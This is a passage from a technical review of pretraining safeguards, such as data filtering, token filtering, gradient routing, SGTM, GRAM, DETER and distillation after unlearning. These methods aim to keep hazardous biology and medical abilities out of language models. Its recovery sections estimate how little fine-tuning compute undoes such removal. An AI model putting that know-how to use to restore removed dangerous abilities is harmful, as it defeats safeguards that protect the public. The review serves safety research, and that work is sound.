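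Much of the work went into choosing a classifier. One approach gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written description of what to flag, and another fine-tuned a much smaller model on labelled examples. A third compared how well an ordinary model and one specialised in harmful material predicted a text. The methods that needed the least compute relied on word patterns or a list of names.

The researchers had no labelled documents for testing these classifiers, so they generated some with a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1 score, 0.96, and the small model came second with 0.94. F1 combines the share of harmful documents a classifier catches with the share of the documents it flags that are actually harmful, and a perfect score is 1. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on all the pretraining data would have been too expensive, so the researchers used the small model for the full scan.

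Chen and colleagues also tried having Claude 3.5 Sonnet check what the small model had flagged. This two-step filter failed, and the resulting model was slightly better at answering harmful questions than one trained without any filter. They suggest the filter failed because real documents differed too much from the generated ones. A classifier's score on a test set therefore can't replace training a model on the filtered data and testing what it knows.

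The small classifier alone worked best. At the chosen setting, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, each with a margin of 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33 per cent reduction, because they count only the part above the 25 per cent expected from guessing:

1 − (30.8 − 25)/(33.7 − 25) = 33 per cent

They found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or harmless chemistry and biology, although the mathematics results were noisy across settings.

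The drop is well outside the stated margins, but it is small in absolute terms, partly because the unfiltered model had little relevant knowledge to begin with. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* gave a 46 per cent reduction by the same formula on the uncorrected WMDP biology questions. The comparison is rough because the models, filters and questions differed. Chen and colleagues did not correct for guessable questions, and they describe the model only as "medium" in size. They left the effects of further training and of information in the prompt to later work, so their result supports filtering as a way to reduce knowledge but not as a lasting safeguard.

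### What developers disclose

Filtering is already used outside research experiments. O'Brien and colleagues list documents from 2025 in which Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic mention filtering harmful content from pretraining data. The documents include Google's technical report on its open Gemma 3 models and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. None explains precisely what the company filtered, how it did so, how much it removed or how it checked the result.

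In 2026, Casper and colleagues similarly complained that model cards, the documents developers publish to describe their models, often omit how much data was removed and how much compute filtering used. In describing its experiment, Anthropic gives more detail about methods and scores, but does not say what share of documents the filter removed or whether released Claude models were trained with it.

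The missing details matter because filtering does not always work. Casper and colleagues cite Wallace and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, who found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Casper's group concludes that success may depend on how developers filter, but without more published detail, it is hard to compare the failure with the successes. The group also suggests that filtering works better for a whole field of science than for a narrow topic within it.

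Developers of specialised biological models have been more specific about what they exclude. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Its developers found that the exclusion made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little loss on other proteins. Such exclusions are easier to define than a filter for web text because biological databases already label sequences by organism.

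A poor filter is also expensive to correct. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover the failure only after a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. Small trial runs could reveal some failures earlier, but Gu and colleagues' results on rare facts suggest that a filter can work on a small model and fail on a larger one. Outsiders would need the developer's comparison with an unfiltered model of similar scale to judge how far filtering has raised C_u for a released model.

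## Token-level filtering and what changes as models grow

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared filtered and unfiltered models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and tested both token-level and document-level filters. They chose medicine as the forget domain because models this small are too weak to show dangerous abilities. They counted symptoms, treatments, physiology and virology as medicine, but not psychology or public health. Biology was the retain domain closest to medicine, so an imprecise filter would damage it first.

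### Labelling single tokens

Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents because a word's meaning depends on its context. "Virus", for example, can belong to medicine or computer security. Rathi and Radford took their first labels from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They used one built for Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. Other language models described each feature and picked out the 600 concerned with medicine.

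A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. The researchers then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, and repeated this until no more tokens were added. They did this to catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter" rather than only the last word.

Running Gemma 2 over the entire training set would have taken too much compute, so the researchers trained a classifier that needs less, using 8.2 million labelled tokens. It combines two small language models, one that processes text forwards and one that processes it backwards, so it can use the context on both sides of a token. A version with 122 million parameters in total had an F1 score of 0.88 on web text, compared with 0.81 for a general-purpose model with 395 million. The final, larger version reached 0.89.

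Rathi and Radford tried two ways of using the labels. With loss masking, the model still reads medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never sees it. Loss masking keeps the surrounding text intact, but the model may still learn something about medical words by using them as context.

### Why tokens beat documents

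Many ordinary documents contain small amounts of medical text. According to the classifier, only about 23 per cent of documents in the training set, a collection of educational web pages, had no medical tokens. A document filter must either keep these fragments or discard the harmless text around them. The document filter in this experiment flagged 18 per cent of documents, and only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

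A model can learn a capability from short fragments of its training documents. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned basic French from the occasional French phrases in them.

Rathi and Radford compared the two approaches by training models of 521 million parameters with filters that removed between 3 and 50 per cent of tokens. At the same medical loss, models trained with token filtering consistently had a lower loss on biology.

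They also instruction-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models and tested them on exam questions. With either kind of filtering, the models scored close to chance on two sets of medical questions. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no visible effect on other subjects. When the models wrote their own answers to health questions, a Claude model judged the token-filtered models correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Document filtering had a milder effect. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

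### Measuring the slowdown

The main result uses a measure called compute slowdown, which is how many times less compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the filtered model's loss on the forget domain:

slowdown = C_f / C_b, where L_b(C_b) = L_f(C_f)

Here C_f is the compute used to train the filtered model, and L_f(C_f) is its loss on the forget domain. C_b is the compute at which an unfiltered model, with loss curve L_b, reaches the same loss. If an ability always appears at a particular loss on the forget domain, the slowdown at that loss equals the factor by which filtering raises C_u.

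For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, Rathi and Radford report a slowdown of over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering.

The 7,000-fold slowdown appears to be an extrapolation. The researchers trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size. By the formula 6ND, the largest model took about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the smallest about 4.5 × 10¹⁷, a ratio of about 890. A slowdown of 7,000 implies a C_b of about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, enough for a model of only about 22 million parameters. The appendix lists settings for a 13-million-parameter model, but the paper mentions a model of that size only as the basis for a weak classifier. The researchers describe their method as interpolation, but without a smaller unfiltered model they must have extended the unfiltered trend below its smallest model. The figure for document filtering doesn't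 have this problem, since it corresponds to an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters.

The extrapolation probably exaggerates the slowdown because it assumes that loss follows a straight line on logarithmic axes. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, loss levels off towards a floor as models grow, so the curve is steeper for small models than for large ones. A steeper curve would reach the filtered model's loss at a higher C_b, which means a smaller slowdown. It is safer to conclude only that the largest model trained with token removal had a higher medical loss than the smallest unfiltered model, which implies a slowdown of at least 890.

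Loss may also make the model look less capable than it is. A model that was never trained to predict medical words will give them a low probability even where predicting them requires no medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss masking has a built-in advantage on this measure, which is partly why they added the exam questions and written answers.

Even a very large slowdown can mean a fairly short delay. If budgets grow fourfold and compute requirements fall sixfold each year, as before, a 7,000-fold slowdown would cause a delay of about 2.8 years, and a 30-fold slowdown about 1.1 years. These estimates also assume that the slowdown would be the same for frontier models, which nobody has tested.

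### Errors in the labels

The classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11 per cent of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the results. A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and each further increase mattered less. This is because a good filter leaves so little medical text behind that the first few errors multiply the amount.

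A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removal. This removes nearly all the medical text but also much harmless text, and performance drops on both the medical domain and the retain domain. But larger models can learn the retain domain from the remaining text, so the trade-off improves with scale.

Good labels for single tokens may not exist for dangerous subjects, but classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents worked almost as well as those trained on token labels. When a weaker classifier supplied the labels, a strong token classifier outperformed it, but a strong document classifier did worse than the weak one that supplied its labels.

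Filtering has to start early. Filtering that began only after 40 per cent of training was about ten times less effective, so a developer who filters only the mid-training data would lose much of the benefit.

### Refusing questions about an unknown subject

A model that has never seen dangerous material might fail to recognise it, and so could be harder to train to refuse dangerous requests. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer general ones. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more general requests. The document-filtered model refused general requests almost as often as health questions.

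The researchers think that refusal training is easy here because the model only has to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. In another test that supports this, small token-filtered models could tell medical text from other text about as well as unfiltered models, but they were much worse at telling neurology papers from infectious disease papers. It could therefore be hard to train a filtered model to refuse questions about one branch of the removed subject but discuss another.

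### What a widening gap means

Rathi and Radford found a larger slowdown in larger models, and conclude that filtering becomes more effective with scale. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found a similar trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using a slightly different measure. They suggest that small models gain mostly from general features of language, which filtering leaves in place.

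A larger slowdown means that larger filtered models fall further behind unfiltered models of the same size, not that they know less about the forget domain than smaller ones. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the filtered models' medical loss still fell as compute increased, but with a smaller exponent.

A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose that the two kinds of model have the same loss at compute C₀. From there, the unfiltered models' loss falls with an exponent of 0.10 and the filtered models' with an exponent of 0.05:

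| Compute of filtered model | Its loss compared with the start | Compute of unfiltered model with equal loss | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₀ | 1.00 | C₀ | 1 |
| 100 C₀ | 0.79 | 10 C₀ | 10 |
| 10,000 C₀ | 0.63 | 100 C₀ | 100 |

In general, if α is the scaling exponent for unfiltered models and β is the exponent for filtered ones, the slowdown at compute C is (C/C₀)^(1 − β/α). When β is smaller than α, the slowdown grows without limit, but filtered models still eventually reach every loss that unfiltered ones do. For example, if β is half of α, an ability that appears in unfiltered models at 100 C₀ appears in filtered models at 10,000 C₀. More demanding abilities are delayed longer.

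Filtering would prevent an ability only if the filtered models' loss levelled off above the point at which the ability appears. A widening gap between filtered and unfiltered models does not show this, because the gap can also widen while both losses keep falling. A developer would have to fit a curve with a floor to the filtered models' losses alone, using models large enough to show that the floor is real.

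The slowdown may also stop growing. If the simple frequency arithmetic holds, a given filter raises C_u by the same factor no matter how demanding the ability is. The slowdown would then grow as general language skills account for less of the improvement, and level off at that factor.

The effect of filtering could shrink as models grow if larger models learn from rare passages that small ones don't learn from, as in Gu and colleagues' experiments. Rathi and Radford suggest that very capable models might learn a dangerous ability from a few examples that the filter missed. Their largest model is too small to rule this out.

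### Viral proteins from 8 million to 3 billion parameters

Maiwald and colleagues studied a wider range of sizes in a different kind of model, the protein language model. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn to fill in hidden ones from the rest of the chain. They trained models with the widely used ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with one run for each combination of size and filter. Their forget domain was viral proteins. Of the two widest filters, one removed all viral proteins (0.9 per cent of the sequences) and the other also removed their close relatives (4.8 per cent in total).

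One of the main tests was to predict the effects of mutations. The researchers compared each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements from 31 experiments on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means they have no relation.

As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, their average correlation on viral proteins, the forget domain, rose by 0.196. The models trained without viral proteins still gained 0.071, or 36 per cent as much (95 per cent confidence interval: 13 to 60 per cent). On non-viral proteins, they gained 99 per cent as much as the unfiltered models, so the filter was very selective.

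Loss shows the same pattern. The gap in viral-protein loss between these filtered models and the unfiltered ones widened from 0.006 at 8 million parameters to 0.173 at 3 billion, although loss fell for both. The gap also widened during training. Over the last third of training at 650 million parameters, viral loss fell by 0.037 for the unfiltered model and by 0.010 for the model with the widest filter, so the filtered model was still learning about viral proteins, but at roughly a quarter of the speed.

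The average effect came mostly from one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. They accounted for about 77.5 per cent of the increase in viral loss at 3 billion parameters. They were also the only family with a clear drop in mutation prediction at that size, 0.342, compared with 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The small drop doesn't necessarily mean that the filter failed on influenza, because a filter can't remove knowledge that a model would not have gained anyway. The unfiltered models predicted retroviruses best, and the families they predicted well generally lost the most.

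Narrow filters had much of the effect of wide ones. At 650 million parameters, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans raised average viral loss by 0.102, while a filter that removed 42 times as many sequences raised it by 0.161. The effects of narrow filters were mostly limited to the families they removed, which suggests that these models need data on a viral family to predict its proteins well.

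Some of the ability still came from permitted data. The researchers fine-tuned the most heavily filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 per cent of its gap to the original unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning and stayed 0.091 ahead.

### The cost of recovery

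Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the viral sequences they had removed. Fully recovering the viral loss at 3 billion parameters took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. This excludes the cost of finding the data, but most viral protein sequences are public. At 650 million parameters, the retraining slightly worsened performance on non-viral proteins.

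Those costs are for the group of proteins that recovered most slowly, which come mainly from viruses that infect bacteria. The proteins from human-infecting viruses, which filtering had damaged most, recovered much faster. At 650 million parameters, their recovery took at most 500 steps, which would cost less than 2 dollars at the same prices.

Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery took a larger share of pretraining tokens in larger models, and they point out that Rathi and Radford had found the opposite. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to match an unfiltered model's medical loss. As models grew, recovery became easier even more quickly after unlearning with RMU than after filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring medical loss took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, and 13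 times as many after token removal as after RMU.

The most obvious design difference is the amount of pretraining. Rathi and Radford increased the training data in proportion to model size, while Maiwald and colleagues used 315 billion tokens at every size. Even if Rathi and Radford's models had all recovered after the same number of tokens, the share of pretraining this represents would have fallen thirtyfold from the smallest model to the largest.

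Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, provide absolute numbers for models much like Rathi and Radford's. They also used medicine as the forget domain and about 20 pretraining tokens per parameter. The table compares their results for document filtering with those for the most heavily filtered protein models, after converting the latter from compute to tokens:

| Filtered models | Parameters | Tokens to recover | Share of pretraining tokens (per cent) |
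|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 150 million | 260–390 million | 0.08–0.12 |
| Protein | 650 million | 920–1,050 million | 0.29–0.33 |
| Protein | 3 billion | 790–1,310 million | 0.25–0.42 |
| Medical | 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.006 |
| Medical | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005 |

For the medical models, the number of tokens barely changed while the share fell about twelvefold. With token filtering, Glarou and Jaggi found that the number rose slightly, from 0.16 to 0.23 million tokens, but the share still fell about sixfold. They removed more tokens from the largest model's data, which may explain part of the rise.

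The amount of pretraining therefore explains why the shares move in opposite directions, but not why the protein models needed more tokens as they grew. One likely reason is that filtering had barely affected the smallest protein models, so they had almost nothing to recover. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during fine-tuning, may also matter. Maiwald and colleagues used the same rate for every model, while the researchers in both medical studies chose the rate that restored each model fastest. A better rate for each protein model might have reduced the number of tokens needed by different amounts at different sizes.

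It isn't clear that the protein models' share rose between 650 million and 3 billion parameters. The ranges overlap because the researchers tested the largest model at only four points during recovery. The compute did rise, but the larger model uses about four times as much compute per token, which could account for the whole increase.

Someone trying to restore an ability has to supply all the compute it takes, whatever share of pretraining compute that is. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the compute needed to undo document filtering rose about sevenfold from the smallest model to the largest, because the larger model uses more compute per token. Even for the largest model, undoing the filtering would take an H100 only a few seconds at the efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assume.

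That figure may make medical knowledge look easier to restore than it is. Both medical studies fine-tuned filtered models on articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and counted a model as recovered when its loss on other PubMed articles matched the unfiltered model's. The unfiltered model had learned from educational web pages, so a filtered model could catch up partly by adapting to the style of journal articles. O'Brien and colleagues instead tested their models on specific questions. They report that their filtered models withstood about 300 million tokens of further training, roughly 3,000 times as many as the largest document-filtered medical model needed to recover its loss.

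## Confining or suppressing an ability during training

Data filtering changes only which text a model trains on. Hazardous text that the filter misses still trains the whole network, and the hazardous text it catches goes unused. Several newer methods change how the model learns from hazardous text. Some confine the unwanted ability to a few parameters that developers can later delete, while another uses the filtered-out documents to suppress the ability during pretraining.

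### Gradient routing

The gradient gives, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. A procedure called backpropagation calculates it, working from the last layer back to the first. In ordinary training, any text can change any parameter. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply the gradient by weights that differ from one text to another. If v is a value inside the network and each u is a value that depends directly on it, then:

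routed gradient at v = Σ_u α(v,u) × (routed gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v

When every weight α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. Setting α to 0 on a connection stops the text from changing parameters through that connection. The α weights apply only to learning, so the model still uses its whole network to make predictions.

To remove an ability, the researchers add extra units to some layers and train the model from scratch, routing text from the domain to be forgotten to those units. They then delete the units and briefly train the model on harmless text to repair the damage.

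In their largest test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "viruses" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of eight layers. They measured the loss on general web text and on biology papers from WMDP, the proxy benchmark used in *Deep Ignorance*:

| Rise in loss | Biology papers | General text |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after deletion | 1.687 | 1.939 |
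| After repair and retraining on biology | 0.182 | 0.032 |

Deletion at first damaged the model's predictions on general text more than on biology. The researchers repaired the model with 32 training steps, then retrained it for 20 steps on two biology papers to see whether the knowledge would return. The remaining rise of 0.182 in biology loss means that the model gave the correct token about 17 per cent less probability on average, compared with 3 per cent less on general text. The rise was almost as large, at 0.171, when the researchers excluded the 20 routed tokens, so the model had lost more than those words. But retraining on two papers is a very mild attack, and someone with thousands could probably recover much more.

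### Why unlabelled text ends up in the same place

Surprisingly, 20 tokens were enough to affect a whole subject. Cloud and colleagues saw the same effect when they routed the word "California" to a single position in the activations of a 303-million-parameter model. Words they had not routed, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", also became associated with that position.

In an effect called absorption, training on the routed text creates units that are useful for the wider subject. Those units are also active when the model reads related unlabelled text, and they help predict it. This leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct, so the other parameters learn less about the subject.

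A comparison on children's stories supports this explanation. The forget domain was stories that mention forests or trees, and the models had 28 million parameters. When some of these stories lacked labels, gradient routing removed the ability better than filtering did. DEMix, an older method, did not have this advantage. It uses a separate module for each kind of story and runs only one at a time, so the forest module is inactive when the model trains on an unlabelled forest story and can't absorb anything from it.

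When the labels were complete, filtering withstood retraining best. Gradient routing also worsened performance on the other stories, and routing more text made this worse. Gradient routing is therefore most useful when a developer can't find all the hazardous text.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to reduce this damage. The original method blocks gradients as they pass back through the activations, which distorts the gradients that reach earlier layers. It also lets forget-domain text change some parameters that developers keep. The new version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), calculates all the gradients normally, then sets those of the protected parameters to zero.

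It dedicates a few attention heads and other units in every layer to the forget domain, and treats text according to its label:

| Label of the text | Parameters in use | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Forget domain | All | Only the dedicated ones |
| Retain domain | All except the dedicated ones | All except the dedicated ones |
| None | All | All |

Training on the retain domain without the dedicated parameters prepares the model for their deletion. Most text can remain unlabelled, because absorption should direct what the model learns from any hazardous passages in it towards the dedicated parameters.

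The researchers tested this by training a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the ability to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model's Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of these two token counts leakage, which here was about 0.7 per cent. With filtering, leakage is 100 per cent by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

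The full dataset contained 718 million Spanish tokens. By simple frequency arithmetic, a filter that misses a fifth of them raises C_u fivefold, while learning the equivalent of only 965,000 tokens raises it about 740-fold. The 740-fold figure probably overstates how well the method works, because deleting parameters can make some words artificially improbable, and the researchers corrected for this in their other tests but not in this one.

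Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues also measured how much unlabelled Spanish text would change the parameters relative to their size, and found the largest changes mainly in the dedicated parameters. This is direct evidence of absorption, although only in very small models.

### Masking compared with weak and strict filters

The more realistic test used Wikipedia, a model with 254 million parameters and biology as the forget domain. A weak filter removed articles classified as biology, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Shilov and colleagues express each result as a compute penalty, the percentage of compute that an unfiltered model could save and still reach the same loss:

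| Compute penalty (per cent) | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95 | 96 | 99 |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7 | 67 | 38 |
| General knowledge | −10 | −15 | 5 |

The penalties on general knowledge are negative for filtering because the filtered models were trained on more general articles in place of the removed ones. The paper also gives SGTM's general penalty as 6 per cent. The original form of gradient routing was far less efficient. Its losses at the end of training were about the same as the weakly filtered model's a fifth of the way through.

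A 95 per cent penalty corresponds to a 20-fold compute slowdown, and a 99 per cent penalty to a 100-fold slowdown. The 100-fold figure is less certain because it is very sensitive to rounding and falls outside the range of the experiment, in which the smallest unfiltered model used about 56 times less compute than the largest.

Further training on biology narrowed the differences. The SGTM model and the strictly filtered one both took 92 million biology tokens to recover the unfiltered model's loss, and the weakly filtered one took 85 million. A model that had unlearned biology with RMU took 13 million. SGTM started with a worse general loss, which might have slowed its recovery. When the researchers compared it with partly trained filtered models that started with about the same general loss, SGTM was roughly as durable as the weak filter. SGTM's biology loss fell faster at first, so some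 of the removal was probably superficial.

On these results, the weak filter looks like the better choice for a developer who wants the model to keep its knowledge of related sciences. It was almost as durable as SGTM and did much less damage to medicine and chemistry. The case for SGTM is stronger when labels are poor, as in the Spanish experiment, where its advantage disappeared once the classifier found all the Spanish text.

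SGTM could also provide two models from one training run, a full one for trusted users and a restricted one for everyone else. But with the settings in the table, the full model was already poor at biology, with a penalty of 85 per cent before deletion. With looser masking, the penalty was 30 per cent before deletion and 88 per cent after. Developers therefore have to accept less complete removal to serve trusted users well.

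### Modules for users with different permissions

Roland and colleagues developed a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) with such users in mind. Each transformer layer contains an MLP, a small network that processes every token separately. GRAM keeps a large core MLP and adds a smaller module for each restricted subject. The layer's output is the sum of the active parts:

h_out = Σ_i m_i E_i(h_in)

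Here h_in is the input, E₁ is the core, and E₂ onwards are the modules. Each m_i is 1 if part i is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. Removing an ability means setting its module's m_i to 0 in every layer.

When the model trains on a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module are both active. The batch always updates the module, but it updates the core and other shared parameters only with a probability the developer sets. In a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, raising this probability from 0 to 1 improved performance on subjects whose modules were left on, but also on those whose modules were switched off.

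For general text, the core always learns, and sometimes a randomly chosen module is active and learns too. When no module was ever active on this text, the core worked well alone but noticeably worse with a module switched on. When a module was always active, the core came to depend on it and worked badly alone.

The main test used 800-million-parameter models and four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. The training data contained about 40 million tokens on each subject, plus a total of 16 billion tokens of web pages, other code and general scientific papers. The general papers had the same format as the restricted ones, so that the tests would measure knowledge of the subject rather than familiarity with academic style.

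GRAM roughly matched filtering on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. It also withstood further training much better than an unlearned model, though this attack used only about 0.5 million tokens per subject. A simpler method did about as well. It trains a model on general text only, then adds LoRA adapters (small sets of trainable parameters) for each restricted subject.

When several subjects were switched on at once, GRAM's performance held steady, while the adapters interfered with one another. With four modules that work in any combination, one GRAM model can offer 16 sets of permissions. A hospital could have virology without cybersecurity, for example, and a security firm the reverse. Filtering would require a separate training run for each set. For the five sets in the main comparison, Roland and colleagues calculate that GRAM needs a fifth of the training compute that filtering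 does.

GRAM also did better than filtering when half the training data had no labels. In this test, on 400-million-parameter models, all the modules were active and learned from unlabelled text. The compute ratio is the share of its training that an unfiltered model needed to reach the same loss as the tested model, so a lower ratio means better removal. On the removed subjects, the ratio was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. These ratios mean slowdowns of about 1.7 and 1.2 times, so neither method would have delayed the ability much.

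### Whether modules work better in larger models

GRAM performed similarly to filtering at every size up to 5 billion parameters, so the gap between GRAM and unfiltered models also widened with size. The two largest sizes had only one run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, the subject it was supposed to keep, which Roland and colleagues attribute to an interaction with the training settings.

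Larger models also seemed to resist further training better, but this attack used about 0.5 million tokens per subject at every model size, while the original training data grew with the model. By the proportions in the paper, the attack equalled about 22 per cent of a subject's original training tokens for the smallest model and 0.2 per cent for the largest. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that this difference would produce such a trend. The result therefore doesn't show that restoring an ability takes a larger share of the original data in larger models.

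They also don't know how instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would affect the separation between modules. Post-training could transfer some of a module's knowledge to the core, especially if the module is on during it.

### Raising the loss on removed documents

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, has no parts to delete. It starts with an ordinary document filter, which in their experiments removed the most medical documents until they made up 20 per cent of all tokens. It then uses the most clearly medical of these for suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step that makes it worse at predicting them. In simplified form:

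θ ← θ + cη∇loss(removed documents)

Here θ stands for the parameters, η for the current learning rate, and c for the strength of suppression. This step adds the gradient to raise the loss, whereas ordinary training subtracts it. The step takes about 2 per cent more compute and a third to a half more memory.

In the recovery test on PubMed articles, DETER took more tokens to undo than filtering alone at every size, and its advantage grew:

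| Parameters | Filtering alone (million tokens) | DETER (million tokens) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.39 | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.47 | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 1.58 | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 2.09 | 20 |

At the largest size, applying RMU to the filtered model increased the tokens needed for recovery to only 0.15 million, while token filtering without suppression required 0.23 million. DETER had almost no effect on general loss. It damaged performance on biology questions somewhat more than document filtering did, but far less than it damaged performance on medical ones.

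The advantage was less clear on medical exam questions. In the two largest models, DETER was still ahead of document filtering at the end of a longer attack, but token filtering had caught up with DETER. In absolute terms, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 per cent of pretraining, or about a minute of computing on one H100 processor.

The recovery test can matter more than the method. Shilov and colleagues' weakly filtered model needed 85 million tokens to recover, about 700 times as many as Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model of similar size. One likely reason is that Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model had trained on Wikipedia articles like those in the test, while Glarou and Jaggi's medical models could recover partly by adapting to the style of journal articles.

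A high loss before the attack is also a poor predictor of how well suppression will withstand it. Most training algorithms keep a running record of past gradients. When Glarou and Jaggi let ordinary training and suppression share this record in a 113-million-parameter model, medical loss rose by 10.99, compared with 0.47 when the records were separate. Yet recovering the medical ability took almost the same effort in both cases, 1.62 and 1.66 times that needed after filtering. Nearly all the extra loss disappeared within a few steps of the attack. Sharing the record also severely damaged the model's ability in biology.

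### Starting suppression early or late

With the number of suppression steps held constant, starting later made the ability harder to recover. At 521 million parameters, recovery took 13.5 times as much effort as after filtering if suppression ran from the beginning, and 16 times as much if it began 60 per cent of the way through training, but the later start did more damage to performance in biology. At 224 million parameters, the gap was larger, with 4.1 times for the early start and 6.8 for the later one, so starting early sacrificed less resistance to recovery in the larger model.

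Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model early in training has not yet separated medical features from general ones, so suppression disrupts both. Larger models may separate them sooner. A developer still has reason to filter from the beginning, as these experiments did, because Rathi and Radford found that delaying the filter made it much less effective. Training that targets a model's behaviour may need a different schedule.

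Labelling errors can do more harm with DETER than with filtering. If a filter wrongly flags a useful document, the model does not train on it, but DETER may train the model to predict it badly. The researchers therefore set a strict threshold for choosing which documents to suppress. About 94 per cent of the documents above it were medical, but it caught only about half of all medical documents. They tested the method only on medicine, with one pretraining run per model, and have not tested suppression together with token filtering.

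### Distillation after unlearning

All these methods require a developer to choose the forget domain before or during pretraining. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) offers an option for a model that already has the unwanted ability. The researchers first apply an unlearning method to it. They then train a new model, with the same architecture but random initial parameters, to match its output probabilities. For each token, training reduces this measure of the difference between the two:

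Σ p_teacher × ln(p_teacher / p_student)

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The new model learns to behave like the unlearned model without inheriting its parameters, where the old ability may remain.

An experiment in the same paper supports this reasoning. Training an existing model to imitate an ideal model that lacked the ability did not make the removal robust, but training a randomly initialised model on the same outputs did. Two models can therefore behave alike while one still contains knowledge that further training quickly restores.

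Distilled models regained the ability much more slowly than models that had only unlearned it. This held for all three unlearning methods tested, although combining distillation with RMU was less effective when the ability being removed was arithmetic. As with ordinary unlearning, developers can test a finished model before deciding what to remove.

However, distilling a model after unlearning takes much more compute than unlearning alone. Training usually takes six operations per parameter for each token, and running a teacher of the same size adds about two more. If the new model needed as many tokens as the old one, distillation would take about a third more compute than repeating pretraining. A developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one would need little extra compute, since only the unlearning step is new.

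### Labels, compute and trust in deletion

The methods differ in what a developer must supply and in what could go wrong:

| Method | Labels | Compute | Main point of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | Tolerates many missed documents | About 5 per cent penalty on general knowledge | Deletion removes the ability |
| GRAM | One label per restricted subject, with some missing | About one ordinary run for all permissions | Switching off a module removes the ability |
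| DETER | A filter, plus precise labels for suppression | About 2 per cent more | Suppression is more than superficial |
| Distillation after unlearning | Examples of the forget domain | A second training run | The unlearned teacher does not pass on the ability |

With SGTM and GRAM, the complete model learns the hazardous material before anyone removes it. In GRAM's main test, the core learned from half of the batches on restricted subjects. A developer therefore has to show that little of the ability remains outside the deleted parts, and can't argue that the model never saw the data. Retraining is a better test of this than the loss immediately after deletion, which can rise simply because the deletion damaged the model.

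A company also has to protect the complete parameters, because anyone who has them could switch the restricted abilities back on. It would have to delete the restricted parts before releasing the model for download. To serve trusted users from its own computers, it has to keep those parts, and a thief who copied the full set would get every restricted ability without further training. Filtering avoids this risk only if the company doesn't also keep an unfiltered model for trusted users.

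Shilov and colleagues also expect SGTM to share filtering's weakness to hazardous information in the prompt.

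## When wanted and unwanted abilities depend on the same skills

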